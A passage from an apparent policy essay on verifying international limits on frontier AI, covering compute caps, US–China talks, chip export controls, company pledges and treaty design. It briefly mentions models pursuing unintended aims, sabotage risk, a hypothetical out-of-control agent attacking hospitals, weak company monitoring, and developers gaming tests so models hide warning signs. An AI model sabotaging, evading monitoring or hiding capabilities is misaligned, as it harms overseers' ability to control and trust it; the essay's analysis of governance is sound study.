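If the world's compute also doubled each year, the number of training runs it could support at the dangerous level would quadruple every year. After three years, parties that kept lowering the cap to match would have 64 times as many possible runs to rule out, even if no new country had joined the agreement.

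Developers are getting better at training one model across several data centres, so a site that is harmless alone may matter in combination with others. This makes it harder to exempt small sites, which inspectors would like to do because there are tens of thousands of data centres in the world and most probably contain few AI chips or none. Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors may be unable to exempt sites with only hundreds or a few thousand AI chips. Harack and colleagues assume that training across sites will lose very little efficiency, and design their system to include small sites from the start.

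Tracking individual chips would work better than searching for large buildings when a project is spread over many sites. So would relying on whistleblowers, since such a project probably needs more people. Neither would solve the problem of falling compute requirements. Baker and colleagues doubt that verification can prevent dangerous uses of AI indefinitely. They think its role may be to monitor the most advanced systems, so that governments understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. Limits on chip production or on research experiments could give governments more time, but with greater drawbacks.

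Monitoring every copy of a model may be possible if its weights stay in a few secure data centres, according to MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work. Once a developer publishes the weights and copies spread, inspectors can't sample them at random, because nobody has a list of them. A small group can also run or modify a model with much less hardware than it took to train, so inspectors can't rely much on counting chips or on whistleblowers.

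### Counting compute and judging safety

A compute cap gives inspectors a number to check. Many governments and companies would prefer a rule that allows powerful models if they are safe, but safety is much harder to judge. In a brief on verifying frontier AI, the United Nations (2025) noted that rules in the European Union, the United States and China require developers to report on their own systems, and warned that such reports cannot replace outside oversight.

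The evaluator METR has had unusually good access to AI companies. It received an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, along with other unpublished evidence (METR, 2026). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. These exercises are among the closest existing equivalents to a safety inspection.

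In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. Misalignment means a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. It found Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

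METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Its judgement was better informed but no more certain. This is discouraging for a treaty based on safety assessments, because Anthropic had volunteered for the review and METR is not a rival. Inspectors from a competing state would probably see less and have more reason to suspect the worst.

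Better instruments could reduce disagreement over how many operations a data centre performed. They would help much less in settling whether a model is safe, because researchers do not yet agree on what evidence would be enough. MIRI notes that AI capabilities are still improving faster than evaluators can learn to test them. Governments that agreed to pause until AI was safe could therefore find a way to verify the pause long before they could agree on when to end it.

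## What existing AI rules and talks show

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026 and discussed AI each time. Their governments agreed to hold talks on AI and to warn each other of incidents. According to the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, the two leaders also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. These agreements include no inspectors or penalties. The only cross-border AI rule that anyone enforces against a great power is one the United States imposed on China.

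### Three summits

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced on 19 May that Trump and Xi had agreed to hold talks on AI between their governments. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*, written within days of the visit, found no matching American statement. Trump's comments suggested that the leaders had discussed little about AI beyond shared safety standards, and the US Trade Representative said they had not discussed export controls on chips.

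In July, Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials had argued for the talks on the grounds that Washington would learn about China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. China could hope to learn the same about the United States. In the formal models, such information can make close rivals race harder when they have no limit in place.

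Experts were also meeting informally. *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (Ruwitch, 2026) described a network of dialogues at think tanks and universities. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the governments held their own first round of talks just before Xi's state visit to Washington in September, while Trump was publicly rejecting new guardrails.

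The September summit produced the most definite results, and each government published its own account of them. The table compares the American and Chinese accounts of all three meetings.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Some discussion of safety standards | The two governments will hold a dialogue on AI |
| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange by November, and a channel for SI incidents | An "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange in November, and a channel for AI incidents |
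| Shenzhen, November | Humans should be involved in military decisions | Xi called for closer communication on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control |

The September texts are almost identical, but the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) uses Trump's preferred name for AI, "super intelligence", while Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) refers only to AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported the White House's statement that both sides had agreed to use the term. The difference hardly matters in practice, but it shows a small risk in relying on one government's account of what both have accepted.

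Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that the September measures have no verification or enforcement and would not restrain either country's AI development. Lonergan classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and reduce the risk of accidental escalation.

Even by that standard, the incident channel is vague. Berkowitz notes that nobody has explained which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to report. The United States and the Soviet Union were more specific in 1971, when they promised to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could start a war. Without a similar definition for AI, a government could stay silent about an incident without breaking any promise.

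The channel could still be useful when an incident is already visible and the other side might misread it. If an American company lost control of an AI agent and the agent attacked Chinese hospitals, Washington would have a strong reason to explain that it had not ordered the attack, so a promise to call in such a case is close to self-enforcing. But if a company lost control of a model inside its own building, reporting it could expose the company's secrets and weaknesses, and its government would have much less reason to call.

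The other side also has to answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, China declined a call from the American defence secretary.

### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). American companies take part in such testing voluntarily. An executive order of June 2026 lets them give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release, but expressly rules out compulsory licensing. The United States could therefore compare testing methods with China, but could not yet promise that every American model would be tested.

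The day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of the commitment from the same interview. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, no "major military operation" should start without human involvement. The broader version might prohibit a drone that chooses its own target, whereas the narrower one might allow thousands of such drones once a general had approved the operation.

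China's account does not make clear which version Xi accepted. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control. The article mentions neither a military understanding nor any results from the dialogue due that month. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

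By 28 November, neither government had explained how the military understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The leaders' next chance to clarify it is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

Even if the text were clear, compliance would be hard to verify. An inspector examining a weapon could perhaps see that it had a button for human approval, but not whether anyone would wait for approval in a war. The commitment restricts how states use AI rather than what they possess, as Vaynman and Volpe recommend for technologies that are hard to inspect. But other countries can see an attack much more easily than they can see who approved it.

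### Wider agreements

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Its signatories include the United States, Britain, Japan, Canada and the EU, but not China. The convention is legally binding on the states that ratify it, and takes effect about three months after five ratifications, including at least three by Council members.

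The convention requires governments to assess AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to provide remedies for people whose rights AI systems violate. It covers public authorities and companies acting for them, while each government may choose how to deal with other private companies. It excludes national defence and lets governments exempt activities that protect their national security. It also largely exempts research on systems not yet available for use. A secret military training run would therefore fall outside it, as would much of the work inside a frontier company before release.

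Members report to a Conference of the Parties, which reviews how they carry out the convention but has no inspectors and cannot fine anyone. The convention has a stronger legal form than the US–China measures, but it leaves out most of what a treaty on frontier AI would have to control.

The United Nations opened its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, to all 193 member states. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the preparations drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments' top priority was building countries' capacity to use AI, while most other groups put safety first. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth.

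A separate scientific panel of 40 members, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, presented its first report at the meeting. The panel warned that by the time evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act, but the chairs declined to recommend any policies because they thought this would politicise the panel's evidence.

This restraint may help governments that distrust each other to accept the same facts, including where the danger begins, which mattered so much in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment. But the process is slow. The panel found that the length of software task that AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, they would handle tasks about three to six times as long by the next Global Dialogue in May 2027, the last one the General Assembly has authorised so far.

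China and the United States are building their own groups too. Twenty-nine countries have signed an agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supplies of chips and minerals, has 24 signatories, and its declaration is non-binding.

| Arrangement | Members | Duties | Outside checks or penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and channel | 2 | To talk and to report undefined incidents | None |
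| Pax Silica | 24 | Non-binding aims on supply chains | None |
| EU AI Act | 27 | Detailed binding rules | Regulators, courts and fines |
| Council of Europe convention | More than 50 supporters, counting EU members | Binding duties on human rights, with security exemptions | Review by the members |
| UN Global Dialogue | 193 | None | None |

The strongest rules in the table are those of the EU, which has 27 members, and the smallest arrangement has almost no duties, so duties do not simply get weaker down the table. The European Commission can fine a company that breaks the rules on general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more. EU members have already accepted common courts and regulators, so the AI Act does not have to be self-enforcing, as a treaty between the United States and China would. Even so, the EU postponed the Act's duties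 for high-risk systems by 16 months in 2026.

The UN process fits the idea that wider membership goes with weaker duties, but there are other explanations. The General Assembly set it up for discussion, so its lack of duties is not evidence that negotiators tried to agree on some and failed. Most UN members also have no frontier AI to restrict. By the scientific panel's figures, the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15 per cent. The other 191 governments would give up little by accepting a cap, but many worry more about getting access to the technology.

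Those figures also suggest that the UN's size is not the main obstacle to a limit on frontier AI. A treaty between two countries could cover about nine tenths of that computing power, yet the two have not concluded one. A few recent cases are not enough to isolate the effect of the number of parties, because the arrangements also differ in subject, purpose and whether a higher authority backs them.

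### Before a crisis or after one

Chatham House, a policy institute in London, argues that serious cooperation on AI may come only in response to a crisis, when doing nothing clearly hurts politicians more than coordinating would. In its view, neither leading power can accept an enforceable agreement now. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and could regulate them at home, so it has no reason to let a treaty constrain them. China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to secret model weights and training methods.

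Chatham House says that international bodies are weak and that the UN, which needs consensus, tends to settle for the least that everyone can accept. Private companies know far more about frontier AI than the officials who would regulate them, and governments increasingly disagree about what counts as credible evidence.

The explanation of American policy seems incomplete. Domestic regulation would slow American companies without slowing Chinese ones, so if Washington ever wants to slow down, it has a good reason to want a treaty. The claim about China is stronger, but it depends partly on technology. If the cryptographic checks engineers are developing succeed, inspectors might be able to confirm compliance without seeing a model's weights.

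History partly supports the crisis argument. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and nuclear inspectors gained wider powers after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme. But neither event destroyed governments' ability to respond, and an AI disaster might. A crisis could also increase distrust if countries blamed each other.

Harack and colleagues estimated that the equipment for less intrusive inspections would take five years of serious effort to develop. If governments began that work only after a disaster, they would have to choose between intrusive inspections and an agreement they could not check.

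Other observers see room for agreement now, but usually on something more modest. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), thought a formal agreement might be nearly impossible, but that Trump and Xi could create political space merely by acknowledging that AI poses risks to both countries. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, also called for more dialogue, and a commentary from Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising.

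After the September summit, ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthrough. It included comments from the Beijing analyst Wang Zichen, who saw the new working-level contacts as an attempt to make stability depend less on the two leaders' friendship. In May, the specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* had been similarly uncertain how promising the new channels were.

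These views are compatible with Chatham House's, since talks could be possible even if enforceable limits are not. The two sides differ on whether talks help bring about limits later. The optimists can point out that the superpowers signed SALT I nine years after setting up the hotline. But by then satellites could count missiles, and the two arsenals were much closer in size, so the hotline may have contributed very little.

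### Chip controls, imposed and not agreed

American export controls have most parts of an enforceable rule, but not the consent that an agreement requires. Since October 2022, companies have needed a US government licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China. The rule also covers chips made in Taiwan, because the factories there use American technology. Deliberate violators can face up to twenty years in prison.

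The rule needs a threshold, and a company can quickly design around one. The 2022 version covered chips that were fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept most of the arithmetic speed but exchanged data more slowly, so it could sell them to China without a licence.

A year later, the Commerce Department dropped the data-exchange condition. The main measure became a chip's arithmetic speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. The threshold is 4,800. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 16,000. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China, which scores about half the threshold.

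The government that imposes such a rule can also relax it alone. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 and more memory. On the same day, the Justice Department announced a case against a smuggling network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Members of the network had replaced Nvidia's labels on chips with those of an invented company. A Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty.

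Nobody knows how many AI chips are smuggled into China. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. At $30,000 each, 140,000 chips would cost $4.2 billion, so the $160 million case would be about 4 per cent of one year's estimated smuggling.

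If all 140,000 chips were H100s, they could also complete nearly ninety training runs a week at the draft treaty's ban threshold of $10^{24}$ FLOP. A leak that a trade official might tolerate could therefore defeat a strict cap on training, though it would matter less if the cap were a thousand times higher.

Chip smuggling usually goes through intermediaries in third countries, so catching it usually depends on those countries' governments. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to suppliers about where servers would end up. American officials could not have arrested them. Chips that report their own location would reduce this dependence, if engineers can make them secure.

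The controls have worked much better on the machines that make advanced chips than on the chips themselves. ASML has never delivered one of its extreme-ultraviolet machines to China. The machines are enormous, only ASML makes them, and customers need its engineers to install and maintain them. Chips are small, numerous and easy to resell. This contrast supports the idea that a rule is easier to enforce when it covers few actors and objects that are hard to hide, although here too the number of actors is only one of several differences.

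Chinese companies could legally get around the original chip controls by renting chips in foreign data centres to train their models, because those rules restrict where a chip goes, not who uses it over the internet. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the restrictions on advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power. Bessent said afterwards that remote access "has been curtailed", but it is too early to know by how much. Enforcing such a limit depends on data-centre operators in many countries knowing who their customers really are, and a Chinese company could rent through a subsidiary elsewhere.

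Compliance does not guarantee that the controls work as intended, either. Chinese companies have made major advances despite them, and American developers accuse Chinese rivals of distilling their models. When Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing restricted purchases. By May 2026 Nvidia had reportedly shipped none to China, and in November Bessent still described a shortage of Chinese orders. He thought Chinese chipmakers were many years behind. If they catch up, the United States will lose much of its control over the chip supply, and any future agreement that relies on a few suppliers will be harder to enforce.

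### Companies' promises and the law against cartels

Seven companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in July 2023, and nine more had joined by the following summer. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53 per cent and the highest, OpenAI's, was 83 per cent. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17 per cent, and eleven companies scored zero. Those eleven may have had good security measures that they did not disclose, but an outsider could not tell whether they had kept the promise.

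At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, and a few others joined later. By the end of 2025, METR counted twelve companies with such policies published. Most of the leading developers had therefore kept that promise, but following a framework when it would delay a product is much harder than publishing one.

In a 2023 policy, Anthropic promised not to train more powerful models unless it could show in advance that its safety measures were adequate. It dropped this promise in February 2026, as *TIME* reported, partly because it saw little benefit in stopping alone while competitors carried on. This is the assurance problem from the formal models, since a company can make such a promise sincerely and still abandon it when its rivals don't follow.

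In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published on 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. This is a smaller request than asking for a slowdown, since they only asked for the means to carry one out. Their willingness to sign publicly is mildly encouraging for verification, because some of them might report a secret violation of an agreement.

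Amodei called for a slowdown in a September essay, and Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the call. Amodei wrote that global pacing would require cooperation with China, but also that the United States should slow China's progress and keep its restrictions on chips. China's foreign ministry responded by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Keeping the restrictions might buy time for an agreement, but Beijing can easily see a joint slowdown that leaves them in place as a way to preserve the American lead.

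The companies soon faced a legal problem at home too. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. To win on that claim, the subscribers would have to prove that the companies had agreed to slow down, not just that several executives shared an opinion.

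The suit matters even if it fails, because a private agreement to slow down would closely resemble a cartel, in which competitors agree to hold back. Antitrust law is designed to make cartels unstable. American courts will not enforce them, and the first member to confess can often escape prosecution. Even with only two companies, one that broke a private agreement on pacing might therefore face no penalty, while the other could end up in court for trying to punish it.

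Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about this in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might make it safer for companies to share test results, but it would not give them a way to punish a rival that refused to slow down. A law requiring every developer to slow down could provide one within the United States, and Amodei's November plan for legislation was a step toward such a law.

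## Designs that could make commitments credible

Negotiators can choose which countries join an AI agreement, who checks compliance and how easily the rules can change, though they have no control over how many countries are able to build frontier AI. *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) offers sixteen conjectures about how governments make these choices. It assumes that governments design institutions to serve their own interests, so a treaty's form should reflect the problems it has to solve.

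### What theory predicts

The table covers fifteen of the conjectures. "Central tasks" means anything members delegate to a common body, from collecting reports to judging disputes. A dash means no prediction.

| As this increases | Membership | Issues covered | Central tasks | Each member's control | Flexibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | – | More | More | Less | Less |
| Temptation to cheat | Narrower | More | More | – | – |
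| Doubt about what others are doing | – | – | More | – | – |
| Doubt about what others want | Narrower | – | – | – | – |
| Doubt about the consequences | – | – | More | More | More |
| Disputes over who gains most | Wider | More | – | – | More |

The remaining conjecture is that the states that contribute most get the most control, as the permanent members of the UN Security Council did.

Each extra member of an AI agreement would make renegotiation slower and give one more government the chance to hold out, so large groups should have fewer vetoes and change their rules less often. But governments that are unsure where a technology is going want vetoes and frequent revisions, in case a rule turns out badly. Koremenos and colleagues suggest that large groups will deal with this conflict by letting a central body adjust the terms.

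They called these ideas conjectures because they had not derived them formally. Koremenos later tested many of them in *The Continent of International Law* (2016), using a random sample of 234 treaties on economics, the environment, human rights and security. About half had a formal procedure for settling disputes, and these were more common where governments had strong reasons to cheat or could not easily see what others were doing. Treaties with uncertain consequences were more likely to have an expiry date or an escape clause.

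These tests support the idea that governments match a treaty's form to its problems. However, researchers had to judge for themselves which problems each treaty faced, and a sensible design may still fail. The sample also includes only agreements that governments concluded, so it provides little evidence about problems that no design could solve.

### Who joins first

In 1998 Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued that a group can often achieve deeper cooperation if the keenest states start alone and admit others over time.

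Suppose the strictest limits that five states would accept are 10, 9, 8, 4 and 3, where a higher number means a stricter limit, and every member must consent to any change. If all five negotiate together, the strictest limit they can agree on is 3. If the first three start alone, they can agree on 8. Later applicants must accept that limit or stay out, and once they join they cannot weaken it without the other members' consent.

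Starting an agreement with the keenest states works badly if they have little AI to restrain. Ten European governments could adopt a very strict cap without slowing any American or Chinese company. An AI agreement has to start with the states that hold most of the capability, which for now are the United States and China, however reluctant they are. Bargaining is simpler with only two founders, but they would still have to settle whether a cap should preserve the American lead, which is the hardest question.

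The founders would also have to recruit other countries quickly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the MIRI draft treaty, estimates that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. By comparison, China and France joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, 24 years after it opened for signature.

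### What members get

Later applicants need a reason to accept rules they did not write. Under the MIRI draft, only members may own or operate large clusters of AI chips, and members deny chips and chipmaking equipment to non-members. This penalizes countries for staying out, as the Montreal Protocol's trade measures did and as Barrett's membership model requires.

If a government values imported chips at 10 a year and freedom from the cap at 6, it does better by joining. But if its own factories can replace half of the imports, it loses only 5 by being excluded and does better outside. Conditional access should therefore work on most of the ten later states in the running example, because they could not make advanced chips themselves. It would work much less well on China, which is building its own chip industry and might build it faster if threatened with exclusion. This is another reason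 to include China as a founder, since it would then help enforce the condition.

Members could also offer rewards. The Non-Proliferation Treaty promised that states without nuclear weapons would have access to peaceful nuclear technology, and an AI agreement could offer medical models, safety research or cheap computing. A government that cares little about superintelligence might accept a cap in return for technology it would otherwise lack.

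The recipient could misuse these benefits, for example by training its own model on the outputs of the one it was given. Suppliers could reduce this risk by keeping the model in a monitored data centre and limiting how many answers each customer receives. The recipient might also worry that, once it had abandoned its own programme, the supplier would cut it off over an unrelated dispute. Guarantees from several suppliers would help, though few countries could give them today.

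Another advantage of using chips and services as incentives is that members can cut off one violator while still supplying everyone else. Chips could therefore serve the same purpose as tariffs in trade agreements, at least against countries that import chips.

### Making governments answer for their companies

International law does not usually treat a private company's act as the act of its government, so a treaty has to give each government a duty to prevent violations by companies in its jurisdiction. Under the OECD's convention against bribing foreign officials, for example, members prosecute their own firms in their own courts, and other members review whether they are doing so. If an AI treaty with the same design covered fifty companies in twelve states, foreign governments could concentrate on assessing the twelve regulators.

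A government might protect a favoured company, or secretly encourage a violation and then blame the company. The treaty could discourage this by penalising the government for its companies' violations, whether or not it knew about them. The government would then have a strong reason to find out what its companies were doing, but it would also need the legal power to stop them.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed American legislation that would provide much of this power. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) describes four of the proposal's five principles in detail, and its companion article, *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), covers the other.

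First, a company would have to assess the risks of a frontier model whenever it started training the model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents. These requirements would cover the period before release, when the company could already lose control of the model or have it stolen.

The second, on testing and auditing, would have government agencies or licensed outsiders test models for biological, cyber, national security and loss-of-control risks. The government could block both internal training runs and public releases. Parekh thinks this, together with the plan's capability thresholds, comes close to requiring a licence to train.

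The third design would place outside evaluators inside companies and give them access similar to that of employees, so they could check whether safety practices worked as the company described. Amodei modelled this on bank supervision, in which examiners work on site.

The fourth design would limit how quickly companies can use AI to improve AI. Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. If a company normally took 120 days between models and could do nothing useful during the wait, its progress would slow by 33 to 43 per cent. It would slow less if staff or older models could continue the work.

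The fifth, pacing the frontier, would block models that reach certain capabilities without corresponding improvements in safety and security. In September Amodei also considered limiting the compute that companies use for capabilities research, but he now prefers capability thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer.

Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The same concern applies to the speed limit. Parekh reports Amodei's view that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If only American companies waited, losing 60 to 90 days with each model, their lead would be gone in two to six generations.

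The plan would therefore work better as part of an agreement with China, but some of its rules would be hard for China to check. American evaluators with full access might be able to judge whether a model's safety had kept pace with its capabilities. Chinese inspectors would be unlikely to get the same access, and even METR could not judge this confidently at Anthropic. A compute cap is a cruder measure of danger, but it gives rival governments a number to verify.

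Anthropic has adopted a weaker speed limit of its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. It has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments, so competitors cannot rely on them as they could on a law.

### The charge of regulatory capture

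VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry shapes the rules to serve itself. People outside the White House were suspicious too. After Amodei's earlier essay, Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) favoured regulation but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

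Anthropic could benefit from a requirement to work with embedded evaluators, which would burden it less than a rival that has none, because it already works with them. It could also benefit from the tighter export controls that Amodei wants, which would hold back Chinese competitors.

Other parts of the plan do not fit the charge, because a company seeking protection would normally ask for the opposite. The rules would cover only companies at or near the frontier, which would spare small newcomers. Amodei also wants American states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they follow the rules.

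The speed limit could help or hurt Anthropic depending on its wording. If the wait applied only after a model that advanced the whole industry's frontier, the leader would have to wait while others caught up. If every company had to wait after each new model, the leader would keep its lead. Congress could reduce the risk of regulatory capture by writing such details itself and giving the regulator enough money to hire independent experts.

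A company can support a useful rule even when it stands to gain from it. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, backed international limits before the Montreal Protocol and stood to profit from substitutes. Amodei's motives are therefore a poor reason to reject the plan, though they do justify examining it closely.

Its political prospects are uncertain. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic, although VandeHei and Allen report that OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for strict limits on the same day. Parekh reports that OpenAI's own proposal did not specify a role for government. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) says the White House might resist a bill.

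### A common inspectorate

Two states can inspect each other, but in a larger group a common body saves work and can keep a shared record of each member's conduct. Koremenos and colleagues give the example of the medieval law merchant, a central figure who judged traders' disputes and recorded how they had behaved, so that a trader who cheated one partner risked losing all the others.

Shared equipment would also help. If twelve governments each used their own sensors, every data centre would have to install sensors of eleven foreign designs, any of which might contain a spying device. All twelve governments could instead examine and approve one open design.

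An inspectorate could also operate in places with disputed legal status. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI.

The inspection body's budget would have to grow with its work. A levy of 1 per cent on chips priced at $30,000 each would raise $3 billion for every ten million sold, so funding for inspection would rise with chip sales. Chipmakers would oppose the levy, but it would come to only $300 per chip.

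The inspectorate's independence is harder to secure, because the great powers would be reluctant to accept its verdict without seeing the evidence, and showing them the evidence could expose every other member's secrets. The inspectorate could let them examine its equipment and methods while keeping the raw data sealed. That might satisfy a government in a routine case, but probably not one deciding whether to respond to an alleged secret superintelligence project.

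### Disputed alarms and graduated penalties

Punishing only after a second source confirms an alarm would protect innocent members, but in the earlier example it cut the chance of catching a cheat from 90 to 81 per cent. By Iklé's inequality, the penalty would then have to exceed about 23 per cent of the gain from cheating, compared with 11 per cent before. Members could therefore require confirmation and still deter cheating if they were willing to roughly double the penalty.

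Penalties could start with switching off the suspect data centre, then move to stopping chip deliveries, withdrawing shared services and imposing wider sanctions. Members can easily reverse the early steps if the accusation proves false. But mild penalties will not deter a government that expects one violation to give it a decisive advantage, and in laboratory experiments, moderate punishment based on noisy evidence left people worse off than no punishment. The severity of the penalty should therefore depend on the strength of the evidence and the size of the violation. A confirmed large training run would bring the heaviest penalty at once, even for a first offence.

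Someone also has to impose the penalty. Koremenos and colleagues note that an institution that relies on its members to impose sanctions will last only if they have good reason to do so. A country that stops selling chips to a violator loses income, and its companies will lobby for an exception. The members could compensate that country from a common fund. They could also make penalties automatic unless every member objects, as the World Trade Organization did with retaliation.

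Speed is the remaining difficulty. Under the MIRI draft, an accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If the governing council then orders an inspection, the government must admit inspectors within 24 hours. The process takes about six days if the council decides immediately, compared with the three months' notice in the Vienna Convention. But 1,600 H100s could reach the draft's ban threshold in about a week, so inspectors might arrive just as the run finished. Switching off the site during the investigation would solve this but could interrupt legitimate work.

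### Limits that move

A fixed compute cap weakens as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer still under the cap after three years could reach a capability that would have taken 27 times as much compute at the start.

Members could agree in advance to cut the cap by a factor of three every year unless they all voted to stop, so that no single government could block a cut by refusing to negotiate. However, a ban that started at $10^{24}$ FLOP would reach $10^{22}$ in a little over four years, a limit that sixteen H100s could exceed in a week. The schedule would gain time but would steadily bring more people under the ban.

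Alternatively, the cap could fall when a model showed an agreed warning sign, such as the ability to do most AI research unaided. This would tie the rule more closely to the danger, but it would also give developers a reason to hide the sign or design tests that their models would fail. To counter this, the stricter limit could apply by default unless developers showed inspectors that they qualified for the looser one. A public warning would then tighten the rules for everyone, which might make rivals less likely to respond by speeding up.

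Governments will bargain harder over automatic rules in the first negotiation because the formula may bind them for many years, as Fearon's model implies. Koremenos and colleagues cite work showing that, under certain conditions, a series of shorter agreements can make bargaining easier while preserving the incentives to comply. For AI, a two-year agreement with automatic cuts might be a reasonable compromise, though each party would have to trust the others to renew it.

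### The MIRI draft, clause by clause

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties to draft a global moratorium on dangerous AI development. The MIRI draft is much more detailed and combines most of the designs above.

| Articles | Main provisions |
|---|---|
| I–II | Members may not build superintelligence. Unauthorised training above the limits counts as an attempt to build it. |
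| III | The United States and China form the first governing council. A technical body runs the agreement and proposes changes. |
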